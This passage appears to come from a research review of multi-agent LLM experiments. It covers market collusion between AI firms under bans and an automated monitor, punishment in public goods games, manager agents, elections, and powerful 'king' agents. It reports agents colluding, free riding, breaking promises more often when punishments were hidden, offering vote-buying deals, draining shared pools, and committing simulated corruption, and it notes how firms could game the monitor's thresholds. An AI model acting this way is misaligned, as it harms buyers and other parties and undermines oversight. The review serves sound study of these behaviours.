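| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | −0.80 | −1.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.93 | +0.67 | −0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | −0.07 | −0.87 |
| GPT-5-mini and Gemini | 3.60 | −0.13 | −1.73 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | +0.07 | −1.20 |
| Grok and GPT-5-mini | 2.93 | −0.20 | −1.33 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six rows. The ban seemed to reduce it with Grok, but GPT-5-mini colluded more with the ban (mean tier 3.60) than without it (2.93). With only 15 runs per mean and six comparisons, one or two differences of this size could arise by chance, so the results don't establish that describing market division gave GPT-5-mini the idea.

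The threat of sanctions alone rarely prevented collusion. The monitor acted in 81 of the 90 enforced runs, and the first sanction took effect in about round 5 on average. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and granted 30 credits, of which firms used 24. Of the 43 enforced runs that ended in the mildest tier, the monitor had acted in at least 34. The regime therefore worked mainly by correcting firms that had started to divide the goods. The scores summarise whole runs, so they do not measure how quickly firms changed course after a sanction, or whether collusion grew over time in the other two regimes.

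### Other markets where a ban worked

Written instructions have worked much better in some other experiments. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), pairs of GPT-5-mini agents set prices for competing products. Agents told to value future profits charged 57 percent more than the competitive price. When the researchers also told them to avoid collusion, without explaining how, prices fell to 29 percent below the competitive level and barely covered costs. Each result comes from five runs.

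*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a similar pricing experiment in which the competitive price was $1.47. An instruction to avoid collusion lowered GPT-5.4's average price from $1.55 to $1.47. But the same instruction raised a small DeepSeek model's average price from $1.67 to $1.90, while its profits fell. The researchers suggest that the extra text made the weaker model less rational, so it charged more than was in its own interest.

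GPT-5-mini obeyed a ban in one market and apparently ignored one in another. Part of the reason may be that a firm setting prices can comply simply by charging less. To comply in the market with two goods, a firm has to make more of the good that costs it more, even though its main instruction is to maximise profit. *Institutional AI* tested only one wording of the ban, on three models in one kind of market. A more capable model or a clearer instruction might have done better.

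The comparison also favoured enforcement because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the fines and credits after testing several versions in pilot runs, but describe no similar search for the most effective ban. However, they fixed the enforcement settings before collecting the reported runs, which reduces the risk that the chosen version had only done well by luck.

### Were the fines or the notices responsible?

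Firms in the enforced regime also received a notice every round with their status, any penalties so far and the other firm's status. The notice advised them to diversify across goods. Firms under the written ban never learned whether they were complying.

These notices could have changed behaviour even when no money was at stake. One GPT-5-mini firm paid its most recent fine in round 11, but its notice in round 25 still listed it as penalised at a rate of 100 percent, with two clean rounds needed for relief. The main comparison had no group that received the same notices without fines, so it can't show how much effect the notices had on their own.

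Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested the opposite combination, penalties without information. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds. In one version, the prompt included a warning that the market was monitored. In another, the simulation deducted penalties from the agents' profits without telling them and showed them only the profit that remained. The penalties grew with how much a firm had overcharged and for how long.

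On a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the price a monopolist would charge, the results were as follows.

| | Average price on the scale | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalties | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |

Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had recognised the penalties. The agents apparently learned only that high prices paid less. Penalties can therefore work without notices, at least on agents that have hundreds of rounds to adjust. But the warning achieved more than half of the reduction at no cost, and with seven runs per version, the difference between the warning and the penalties is uncertain. These results also come from agents told to avoid actions that would "undermine profitability". When the prompt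 included the point that lower prices sell more, average prices were below the competitive level without any intervention.

However, small fines may do very little. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, another copy of the small DeepSeek model acted as a "Warden" that could fine the firms and was told to keep prices low but fine as little as possible. Its fines took about 4 percent of profits, and the average price fell only from $1.67 to $1.64. Without fines, the firms had earned 23 percent more than competing firms would, so losing 4 percent still left them well ahead. With three firms, prices were higher with the Warden than without it.

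The percentage collected can be misleading on its own, since Garra's penalties also took only about 5 percent of profits in the final rounds. By then, lower prices had left little to penalise. A firm that raised its prices again would have paid more, whereas the Warden's fines stayed low while prices were high.

### A high collusion score does not always mean high prices

The tiers in *Institutional AI* measure how firms divide the goods, which is only indirectly related to what buyers pay. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that firms in the original experiment often settled on about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If both firms do this, each favoring a different good, the run counts as severe collusion. But total output of each good is 85 units and the price is $57.50, lower than the competitive $63.33. Each firm earns about $1,438, almost the same as under competition. A firm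 that responded to the ban by producing more of its main good would have helped buyers and still received a high collusion score.

The paper reports profits but not prices. It gives a "profit excess" of 26.6 for firms without rules, but it measures the profit from a whole run against the competitive profit from a single round. Total profits averaged $79,829 per run without rules. The runs lasted at least 25 rounds, since one of the published notices is from round 25. Competing firms would have earned about $72,200 in 25 rounds and $80,900 in 28. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the firms that supposedly colluded earned less than competing firms would have.

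Total profits were 4 percent lower with the ban and 16 percent lower with enforcement. The 16 percent probably includes the fines, so it doesn't show how much buyers gained.

The firms may also not have been colluding at all. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a study of language models trained to trade and set prices, argues that collusion cannot be identified from prices alone, because it depends on how agents would react if one of them deviated from the pattern. Output alone is not enough either. Two firms may avoid making each other's goods because they expect retaliation, or because each has found the good it makes cheaply and stopped exploring. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by making one firm enter the other's market and observing the response.

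Enforcement clearly made firms diversify, as the notices told them to. It probably also made it harder for them to charge monopoly prices, but the published scores do not establish that buyers were better off.

### Two profit-seeking firms are not a mixed population

All the firms in *Institutional AI* had the same goal. Half of the pairs combined different models, but neither firm had instructions to be honest or to exploit the other. An "aggressive" firm can only be one that gained at its customers' expense, and the customers were a formula rather than agents.

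An honest firm would also be in a different position here than in the fishery, because it earns more by keeping the rule than by breaking it, at least until the other firm responds. If it competes in both goods while the other firm stays out of its competitor's good, the honest firm earns $2,000 that round and the other earns $1,200. One honest firm could therefore undermine the arrangement.

Keppo and colleagues varied the patience and model size of paired agents. Two patient DeepSeek agents raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level. When one of the two cared only about immediate profit, prices were 10 percent above that level, because the impatient agent kept undercutting. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one still raised prices 21 percent. This fits the results in *Institutional AI*, where mixing models did not reliably disrupt collusion, and suggests that differences in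 goals disrupt collusion more than differences in models do.

In the same experiments, prices also fell as the number of firms grew, from 36 percent above the competitive level with three patient agents to 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. A larger market may therefore need less enforcement against this kind of collusion, although a monitor would also have more firms to watch.

Suspension was a questionable penalty in a market with only two firms, because suspending one would leave buyers facing a monopoly. The remaining firm would earn the most by charging $72.50 for one good and $77.50 for the other, more than the $70 that buyers pay when two firms divide the goods completely. Suspensions were rare because the program rejected 244 requests for them when the firms had not coordinated for enough consecutive rounds.

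Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to exploit fixed thresholds. For example, firms could qualify for relief from penalties only if concentration was 0.65 or lower. Two firms could meet that condition while each still made 77 percent of the sales of its main good, which the study's own scale would class as strong collusion. The notices named the kinds of behaviour under review but not the numerical limits, so a firm would have had to find them by trial and error. The monitor and the final scores also used the same two measures, so a firm that learned to stay within the monitor's limits would get better final scores, whatever happened to prices.

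## Letting agents punish one another

Without an outside monitor, agents could be given the power to punish each other. People use this power well in some experiments. Fehr and Gächter had people play the public goods game with and without the option of paying to reduce one another's earnings. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
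|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

When players who had started without punishment gained the option, contributions jumped in the first round, before anyone had used it. They fell just as quickly when the option was removed. Players apparently expected others to punish free riders, and others did. In groups with the same members throughout, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two thirds of that round's earnings to punishment. In the earlier four-agent example, a loss of that size would reduce the earnings of an agent that alone kept its tokens from 44 to about 14, less than half of what it could have earned by giving.

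Allowing punishment does not raise contributions everywhere. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Contributions were higher with punishment in 11 cities, but there was no significant difference in the other five. Average contributions rose from 4.9 to 14.1 tokens in Melbourne and went from 6.4 to 5.7 in Athens.

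The cities differed mainly in how often people also punished players who had given at least as much as they had. Such "antisocial" punishment was rare in Boston and Melbourne and common in Athens and Muscat. Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge a likely motive, since punished free riders could guess that generous players had punished them. Free riders have less reason to start giving if generous players are punished too.

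### Agents that could choose a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let language models choose whether to be subject to sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pool.

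Agents in the group with sanctions then saw how much each member had given. They had another 20 tokens, and could spend each one to give another agent 1 token or take 3 away, keeping any they did not spend. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation or track a repeat offender. The prompts gave them no goal.

The first four models in the table are conventional language models. The others are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

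| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Free riding | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
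| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The conventional models kept contributing, and the researchers class them as increasingly cooperative. Contributions from o1-mini eventually fell to zero. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini settled on roughly 10 tokens, while o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting.

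The decline with o1-mini happened even though sanctions were available, because its agents increasingly chose the group without them. One reasoned that giving nothing would maximise its payoff there, since no mechanism enforced cooperation. The o1-mini agents also often explained that they chose a group because it was simpler, which the cooperative models almost never did. In the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues on which this design is based, people moved in the opposite direction, and 93 percent of them had joined the group with sanctions by the final rounds.

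It is unclear how much the sanctions contributed to cooperation in the successful groups. GPT-4o almost never punished and still earned the most. All the models gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. Every agent could always choose the group with sanctions, so there was no comparison population without that option. When the researchers reduced the loss caused by each punishment token from 3 tokens to 1, Llama's average contribution stayed at about 19 tokens, although this was a single run.

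Punishment was also expensive, because each token an agent spent on it took three more from the target. If nobody had contributed or punished, every agent would have earned 40 tokens a round. In the high-effort o3-mini run, agents contributed enough to earn about 47.5, but punishment reduced that to 37, so it cost them more than they had gained by cooperating.

The contrast between conventional and reasoning models may not last. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and the experiments date from early 2025. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and all except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. That game had no punishment and no later rounds, so the newer models might still cooperate in a repeated game. But it would be risky to assume they are as generous as GPT-4o.

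### Punishers that follow instructions

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake et al., 2025) studied a population that was mixed from the start. Eight agents running on Llama-3-70B ordered simulated restaurant meals in two groups of four, and each group split its bill equally. An agent cooperated by ordering the cheap meal and defected by ordering the expensive one, since the others would pay most of the extra cost.

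The researchers assigned each agent one of four strategies, taken from a 1992 mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson:

- A reluctant cooperator defects until someone punishes it, and then cooperates for good. It never punishes others. This is the aggressive agent in the study.
- An easy-going cooperator always cooperates and never punishes.
- A cooperator-punisher always cooperates and punishes defectors.
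- A moralist does the same, but also punishes agents that fail to punish defectors, and agents that let those non-punishers off.

After each meal, agents might copy the strategy of a randomly chosen agent, under the same kind of rule as in the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues. An agent had a 95 percent chance of copying one that had earned 3 points more.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tried three settings for the penalty. In one, the language model chose its size. In the other two, the punisher lost 1 point and the target lost either 3 or 6. They ran each combination once, for ten meals.

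| Starting population | Penalty left to the model | 3:1 | 6:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators took over by the second meal | Moralists and cooperator-punishers replaced them | Moralists quickly took over |
| 3 of 8 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators took over | Moralists took over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers replaced them |

The researchers suggest that when the model set the penalties itself, it made them too small to outweigh the gain from defecting. This would fit the deterrence condition from the first section. But the results give no reason to prefer 6:1 to 3:1, because moralists took over completely once at each ratio. After defection stopped, moralists and cooperator-punishers earned the same, so chance determined which of them spread further.

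The assigned strategies made success much more likely, because the punishers had instructions to punish and the defectors had instructions to reform after a single punishment. The agents followed these instructions almost perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that a strategy of punishing defectors can spread through copying when the penalty is large enough. It does not show whether language models would punish defectors, or reform after being punished, without instructions to do so.

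The published results also record agents' strategies rather than the meals they order. Reluctant cooperators order the cheap meal once they have been punished, so a population of them may contain fewer defectors than it seems to.

### Punishment that did not raise contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) let agents decide whom to punish. Groups of four copies of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, played the public goods game for ten rounds. As in the 16-city experiment, each unit an agent spent on punishment took three from its target. Nobody told an agent to be selfish, so only agents that happened to give little could count as "aggressive". Teo tested six sizes of the model, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

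For comparison, Teo uses human experiments in which punishment raised final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. The agents' final contributions were slightly lower with punishment than without it at every size.

| Model size (billions) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment | Change | Agents punished most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | No clear pattern |
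| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | High contributors |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | No clear pattern |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | High contributors |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | High contributors |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | Low contributors |

Three of the six models punished generous agents more, which would discourage giving. Revenge does not seem to explain this, because agents that were punished in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next. Teo describes the behaviour as a reflex, present from the first round, aimed at whoever gave the most. That fits the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but the 7-billion model punished low contributors more in the first round. Poor targeting also cannot fully explain the lower contributions, because contributions fell most with the 3-billion model, which had no clear target.

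Teo argues more broadly that these models are "static level-k players". In level-k theory, a level-0 player acts without thinking strategically, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, and so on. Teo argues that a model learns in training to associate a type of game with one level, then stays at that level whatever happens during play. Without punishment, human contributions fell by 0.9 tokens a round, but the agents' contributions rose slightly on average at every size, so there was no decline for punishment to stop.

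When asked directly how much it would contribute given a stated average from the rest of the group, the largest model matched changes in that average about as closely as human conditional cooperators do. But it rarely adjusted its contributions during the game, and usually gave its normal amount even when told it was the last round. An agent that does not learn from earlier rounds would presumably not learn from being punished either.

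Teo explains the punishment results separately, attributing the lower contributions to the economic cost of the sanctions. The evidence is a test that called the sanction a "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or "points". No word consistently lowered contributions more than the others. But the price stayed the same throughout, so the test cannot show that cost was responsible.

The differences between labels were also large compared with the effect of punishment. With the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens when the sanction was called "points" to 10.7 when it was called "punishment". With the 7-billion-parameter model, calling it a "fee" gave a final contribution of 16.0 tokens, slightly above the 15.6 without punishment. Punishment clearly did not raise contributions nearly as much as it does among humans, but it is less certain that it slightly lowered them.

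### Why the results differ

The price of punishment cannot explain the disagreement, because all three studies tested a ratio of 3:1, at which each punishment point takes three tokens from its target. In a group of four, that ratio is high enough to deter free riding. An agent gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them, and four punishment points from the rest of the group cancel that gain. In the restaurant simulation, price mattered only in comparison with letting the model make up a penalty.

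A more important difference is that the reluctant cooperators had to reform once punished. In the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents could see the punishments they had received and change their contributions, but they could also move to the group without sanctions.

Teo's agents may not have known they could be punished when they decided how much to contribute. The published prompts for that decision don't mention punishment, and the history they include lists every agent's contributions and the recipient's own earnings, but no penalties. If the punishment runs used these prompts, an agent could notice a penalty only as an unexplained loss. Garra's pricing agents did respond to hidden penalties, but they had 300 rounds instead of ten, and their penalties always followed high prices, while penalties in Teo's experiment often followed generous contributions. Players in Fehr and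 Gächter's experiment knew about punishment in advance, and that knowledge alone raised contributions immediately.

Other details of the prompt can also affect how much agents cooperate. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 open models in five games. In one model, swapping the order of two listed actions lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described the game as a community project, free riding among the o1-mini agents fell from 69 to 46 percent, though in a single run.

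The choice of model probably matters too. Teo's largest model was the only one that mainly punished low contributors, and the two other studies used conventional 70-billion-parameter models that reliably cooperated or followed their strategies. But more capable models do not always do better, since it was the reasoning models that drifted into free riding. Only one of the three studies mixed strategies by design. The others used copies of a single model, so they provide little evidence about how honest agents would treat aggressive ones.

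The human benchmark also varies from place to place. A gain of 12 tokens is typical of the places where punishment works well. Teo's agents look less unusual when compared with people in Athens or Riyadh, where average contributions were slightly lower with punishment than without it.

### Who pays for punishment

Even when agents punish the right targets, the punishers have to give up something of their own. Suppose all seven agents in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are in the group with sanctions, and one gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 instead of contributing them. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing it, it loses 18 and ends up worse off than if it had contributed. If only five punish it, it loses 15 and still comes out slightly ahead.

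If the punishment works and the free rider contributes everything in the next round, each of the others receives about 4.6 tokens more, so all six would be better off if each paid one token to punish. But an agent that doesn't punish keeps its token and still receives the 4.6 if the others punish hard enough on their own. This is called the second-order free-rider problem, because agents can leave punishing to others just as they can leave contributing.

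People partly overcome this problem because many will punish at a loss. Players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment did so even when groups were reshuffled every round, so they were unlikely to benefit if the person they punished reformed. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders. Language models may not be equally willing, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models preferred rewarding to punishing. Cost does not explain that preference, because a reward cost the giver as much as a punishment.

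Rewards also have a second-order problem, because each agent would earn more by collecting rewards and giving none. To make contributing worthwhile, contributors would have to receive about 15 tokens more in rewards than free riders in every round. When the threat of punishment is credible, agents spend nothing on punishing as long as everyone complies, so they have fewer occasions to shirk it.

Moralists offer one solution because they also punish agents that leave punishment to others. This requires agents to see who punished whom, which neither the students in the 16 cities nor Teo's agents could do. It can also entrench a bad norm, as Boyd and Richerson acknowledged in the title of their article, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups". If most agents punished generosity, as some of Teo's models did, moralists following that norm would punish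 any agent that did not join in.

A group can also leave punishment to a single agent, such as a manager in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. The others then no longer have to decide whether to pay for each punishment, and generous members have less reason to fear being punished by their neighbours. Herrmann and colleagues see the damage done by antisocial punishment as one reason modern societies discourage revenge and leave punishment to the state.

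## Giving one agent the power to enforce

A group that leaves punishment to a single manager depends on how the manager uses its power. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* studies this by starting with a plain public goods game and adding features one at a time: talk, agents running on other models, a manager, a salary for the manager, secrecy about punishments, and elections.

This game uses the same tokens and multiplier as the earlier four-agent example, but it has five agents and lasts 20 rounds. An agent gains 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20 of its tokens. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own earnings, and none had instructions to exploit the others, so "aggressive" here describes models that gave little or nothing of their own accord.

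The manager is one of the five players. It sees what each agent contributed, while the others see only the total. Every round it can spend up to 10 tokens from its own payoff on punishment and another 10 on rewards. Each punishment token takes 3 tokens from its target, and each reward token gives its target 3. Five punishment tokens cancel a free rider's gain, so the manager can deter two free riders at once, but not all four workers if they all keep their tokens.

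### Talk raised cooperation before any manager arrived

The table gives the share of turns in which agents cooperated and, after the comma, their average contribution. The researchers counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that always gave half its tokens scored 100 percent. All five agents in a group ran on the same model.

| Model | No talk, first set of runs | No talk, second set | Public and private talk |
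|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100%, 10.0 | 100%, 10.0 | 100%, 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7%, 10.0 | 99.5%, 10.0 | 100%, 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96%, 12.0 | 55.5%, 5.6 | 93%, 18.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64%, 8.4 | 97%, 9.7 | 100%, 15.1 |
| Grok 3 | 16%, 1.5 | 4.5%, 0.4 | 95%, 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0%, 0 | 0%, 0 | 62%, 5.7 |

The two sets without talk used the same rules, yet Gemini's rate differed by 40 points between them and DeepSeek's by 33. Each condition had at most five runs, so smaller differences elsewhere in the study may be due to chance.

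With a manager, Grok cooperated 100 percent of the time and Qwen 56 to 76 percent. The paper compares these rates with the 16 and 0 percent from the first column and concludes that enforcement rescued the defectors. But unlike the groups in that column, the managed groups could also talk. Grok's rate was only 5 points higher than in groups that could talk but had no manager. Qwen's ranged from 6 points lower when the manager role rotated to 14 points higher under a permanent manager.

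Managers did not make Qwen more honest either. Without a manager, 20 percent of its promises about contributions were false, and with one the figure was between 13 and 33 percent.

### Mixed groups with and without a manager

The comparison is fairer for mixed groups because they could talk in both conditions. Each of the first six groups below left out one of the six models.

| Group | Cooperation with an elected manager | Cooperation without a manager | Average contribution without a manager |
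|---|---|---|---|
| All but Qwen | 100% | 99.5% | 18.2 |
| All but Gemini | 99% | 90.0% | 12.5 |
| All but DeepSeek | 99% | 86.5% | 12.9 |
| All but Grok | 99% | 85.5% | 17.1 |
| All but GPT-4o | 99% | 84.0% | 16.8 |
| All but Claude | 100% | 80.5% | 12.9 |
| Four Claude, one Qwen | not tested | 99.5% | 19.5 |

Without a manager, Qwen and Grok drifted towards giving nothing by round 20 in every group that contained both. A manager prevented this decline. Each unmanaged group played only two games, but all five mixed groups containing Qwen changed in the same direction.

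The honest agents seem to have kept giving. In the group without GPT-4o, agents cooperated in 84 percent of turns and gave 16.8 tokens on average, which is possible only if every agent that gave anything gave all 20. The same is true of the group without Grok. Contributions there fell because some agents stopped giving. The rest did not give less in response, though people often do.

The loss of welfare was moderate. Before any punishments or rewards, agents in the unmanaged groups of five models earned an average of 27.5 to 30.9 tokens a round, out of a possible 32. With a manager, the range was 28.9 to 31.9.

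The researchers conclude that a cooperative majority can contain one defector but not two, though their results are less clear. The group without Grok had only one of the two defecting models, Qwen, yet agents still gave nothing in 29 of 200 turns. If Qwen was responsible for all of these, it kept its tokens in nearly three quarters of its own turns. Four Claude agents contained a Qwen agent, but four agents running on different models apparently did not. An elected manager was not always enough either, since groups of three Claude and two Qwen agents cooperated only 80 to 92 percent of the time.

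The researchers also put a permanent manager running on one model over four workers running on another. Groups of Qwen workers cooperated 91 to 95 percent of the time under a Claude, Grok or GPT-4o manager, compared with 56 to 76 percent in all-Qwen groups. The manager's model made a large difference, although the paper concludes that the workers' model decides whether they cooperate. Claude workers contributed 10 tokens under a Qwen manager and nearly 20 under a Grok manager, and the average payoff differed by almost 6 tokens a round.

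It is unclear how these managers got their results. The published table lists no punishments or rewards for any of the six pairings, but its payoffs are too high for the threat of punishment alone to explain. Over 20 rounds, five agents that always give everything gain 1,200 tokens compared with five that keep everything, yet the table shows a gain of 1,520 for Grok workers under a Claude manager. Managers may in fact have handed out rewards, which triple in value when received. The study's ranking of managers by group payoff, with Claude first and Qwen last, may therefore partly measure how generously they gave rewards.

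Experiments with people have also had mixed results on centralising punishment. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players could transfer their power to punish. Cooperators who did not want to punish gave it to others who did, and cooperation lasted where punishment among equals had failed. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) found that a single punisher rarely targeted cooperators, but that cooperation was no higher than with punishment among equals.

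### Paying the manager and hiding its decisions

When the manager received a salary of 5 tokens a round, more agents offered private deals to win votes. Qwen's offers rose from 12 to 26 per 100 turns and Claude's from 20 to 24. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok went from none to between 1 and 7, while GPT-4o still made none.

Not all of these offers were corrupt. One Claude message in this category promised to "advocate for high contributions and reward those who cooperate", which is what a good manager should do. The researchers have not checked their classification of private messages against human judgement. Agents kept only 18 percent of the deals that could be traced from vote to reward.

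Groups with a salaried manager finished 23 to 62 tokens ahead of groups whose manager paid 3 tokens a round for the role. But the salary and the charge alone create a difference of 160 tokens over 20 rounds. If the totals include them, as the payoff formula implies, groups earned more from the game itself when the manager paid for the role.

How an enforcer earns its pay may matter more than whether it is paid. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025), people decided whether to split $20 with another player, and a third player could punish them. Punishers who received a bonus for each punishment punished selfish players more often than unpaid punishers did (72 percent of the time compared with 51), but they also punished fair players more often (23 percent compared with 8). Sharing fell as soon as paid punishers appeared, before they had punished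 anyone. It largely recovered in a version where punishers could punish only selfish players.

*Punishment*, a review of how people use sanctions, describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders promoted cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee. The manager in the token game also received a flat fee, and paid to punish. Managers therefore could not profit directly from unfair punishment, so the game provides little evidence of what they would do if they could keep the fines.

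Two other versions of the experiment reduced oversight of the manager. Under the normal rules, everyone saw whom the manager punished and why. In the "hidden" version only the target knew, and in the "anonymous" version the target saw a loss without any explanation. The table shows the share of promises that agents broke.

| Model | Public punishment | Hidden | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
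| Grok | 0% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini | 4.2% | 11.3% | 7.3% |

GPT-4o's rate of broken promises rose from 0 to 2.4 percent between the public and anonymous versions, while Qwen's stayed at about 21 percent. Most of these changes are tiny. An all-Claude group takes 500 turns over five games, so 2 percent is at most 10 broken promises. The rates also measure honesty among all the players, not just the managers. The study does not report whether managers punished less fairly when nobody could see them, which would test the effect of reduced oversight more directly.

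### Elections work when candidates differ

Agents voted for a manager every five rounds, and the candidate with the most votes won. Groups running on a single model never replaced a manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced one in 4 of 48. The researchers see this as a failure of democracy, with challengers splitting the opposition vote. But the six mixed groups of five models were already cooperating at least 99 percent of the time, so voters had little reason to want a change. In a single-model group, any replacement would also have run on the same model.

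Elections had a larger effect in an experiment where the candidates had different aims. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adapted the GovSim fishery for eight agents, including four candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive. The elected leader set out a policy and reported on the harvest, but could not punish anyone. Across all models, the total harvest with an elected leader was 55 percent higher than without a leader and 17 percent higher than with a permanent one.

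The results for GPT-4o suggest that elections helped by keeping bad leaders out. With honest reporting encouraged, groups harvested 118 units without a leader and 179 with an elected one. Groups with a permanent leader that cared about the group harvested 221, while those with a permanent competitive leader harvested 101, and their resource usually collapsed after one round. Competitive candidates often received no votes. But the candidates' own restraint may explain part of the gain over leaderless groups, because the leaderless groups contained only agents with neutral personalities.

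### Power that an agent can use for itself

A manager that can only hand out penalties and rewards has few ways to abuse its power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* tested what happens when the powerful agent can also take from the common resource. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 that regrew the same way as the GovSim lake. One of them moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. As a "boss", this agent could take at most $30, the same limit as the others, while as a "king" it could take everything that was left. In a third version, the king also told the others how large the pool was and could lie about it.

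The share of games lasting all 12 rounds fell by an average of 35 percent with a boss, 73 percent with a king and 87 percent with a king that could lie, compared with groups of equals. GPT-5 preserved the pool in every game as an equal and as a boss, but in none as a king. GPT-4o-mini also preserved the pool in every game among equals, but as a king it took 96 percent of what remained and ended the game in the first round. GPT-4o preserved the pool in every game even as a king.

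The kings could not punish and had no duty to protect the pool, so they were rulers rather than enforcers. Still, GPT-5's results suggest that limiting what an agent can take may be a better safeguard than relying on its good behaviour in a less powerful role. The same reasoning supports the public list of permitted sanctions that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave their automated monitor.

S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, looked for abuse in a richer setting. Their agents played government institutions such as a treasury, a parliament or a court, each with its own goals and powers. The researchers compared three invented systems:

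- The "communist" system had 21 agents, with authority concentrated in the executive and a central planning body.
- The "socialist" system had 23 agents, including an elected legislature, a constitutional court and a labour council.
- The "federal" system had 28 agents, with separate branches of government and an audit office.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the transcripts in segments and looked for 14 kinds of abuse, including bribery, falsified records and selective enforcement. The table shows the share of runs in which it flagged at least one segment for sufficiently serious abuse. Each result comes from 8 to 12 runs.

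| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 100% | 70% | 90% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 100% | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 88% | 68% | 89% | 82% |

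S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the model, except for models that fail almost everywhere. This fits GPT-5-mini and Claude, whose rates varied more between systems than between the two models. But across all six models, the averages for the three systems differ by 21 points and the model averages by 57. They attribute the high Qwen rates to capability, but Claude had the lowest rates and is far more capable than a 4-billion-parameter model.

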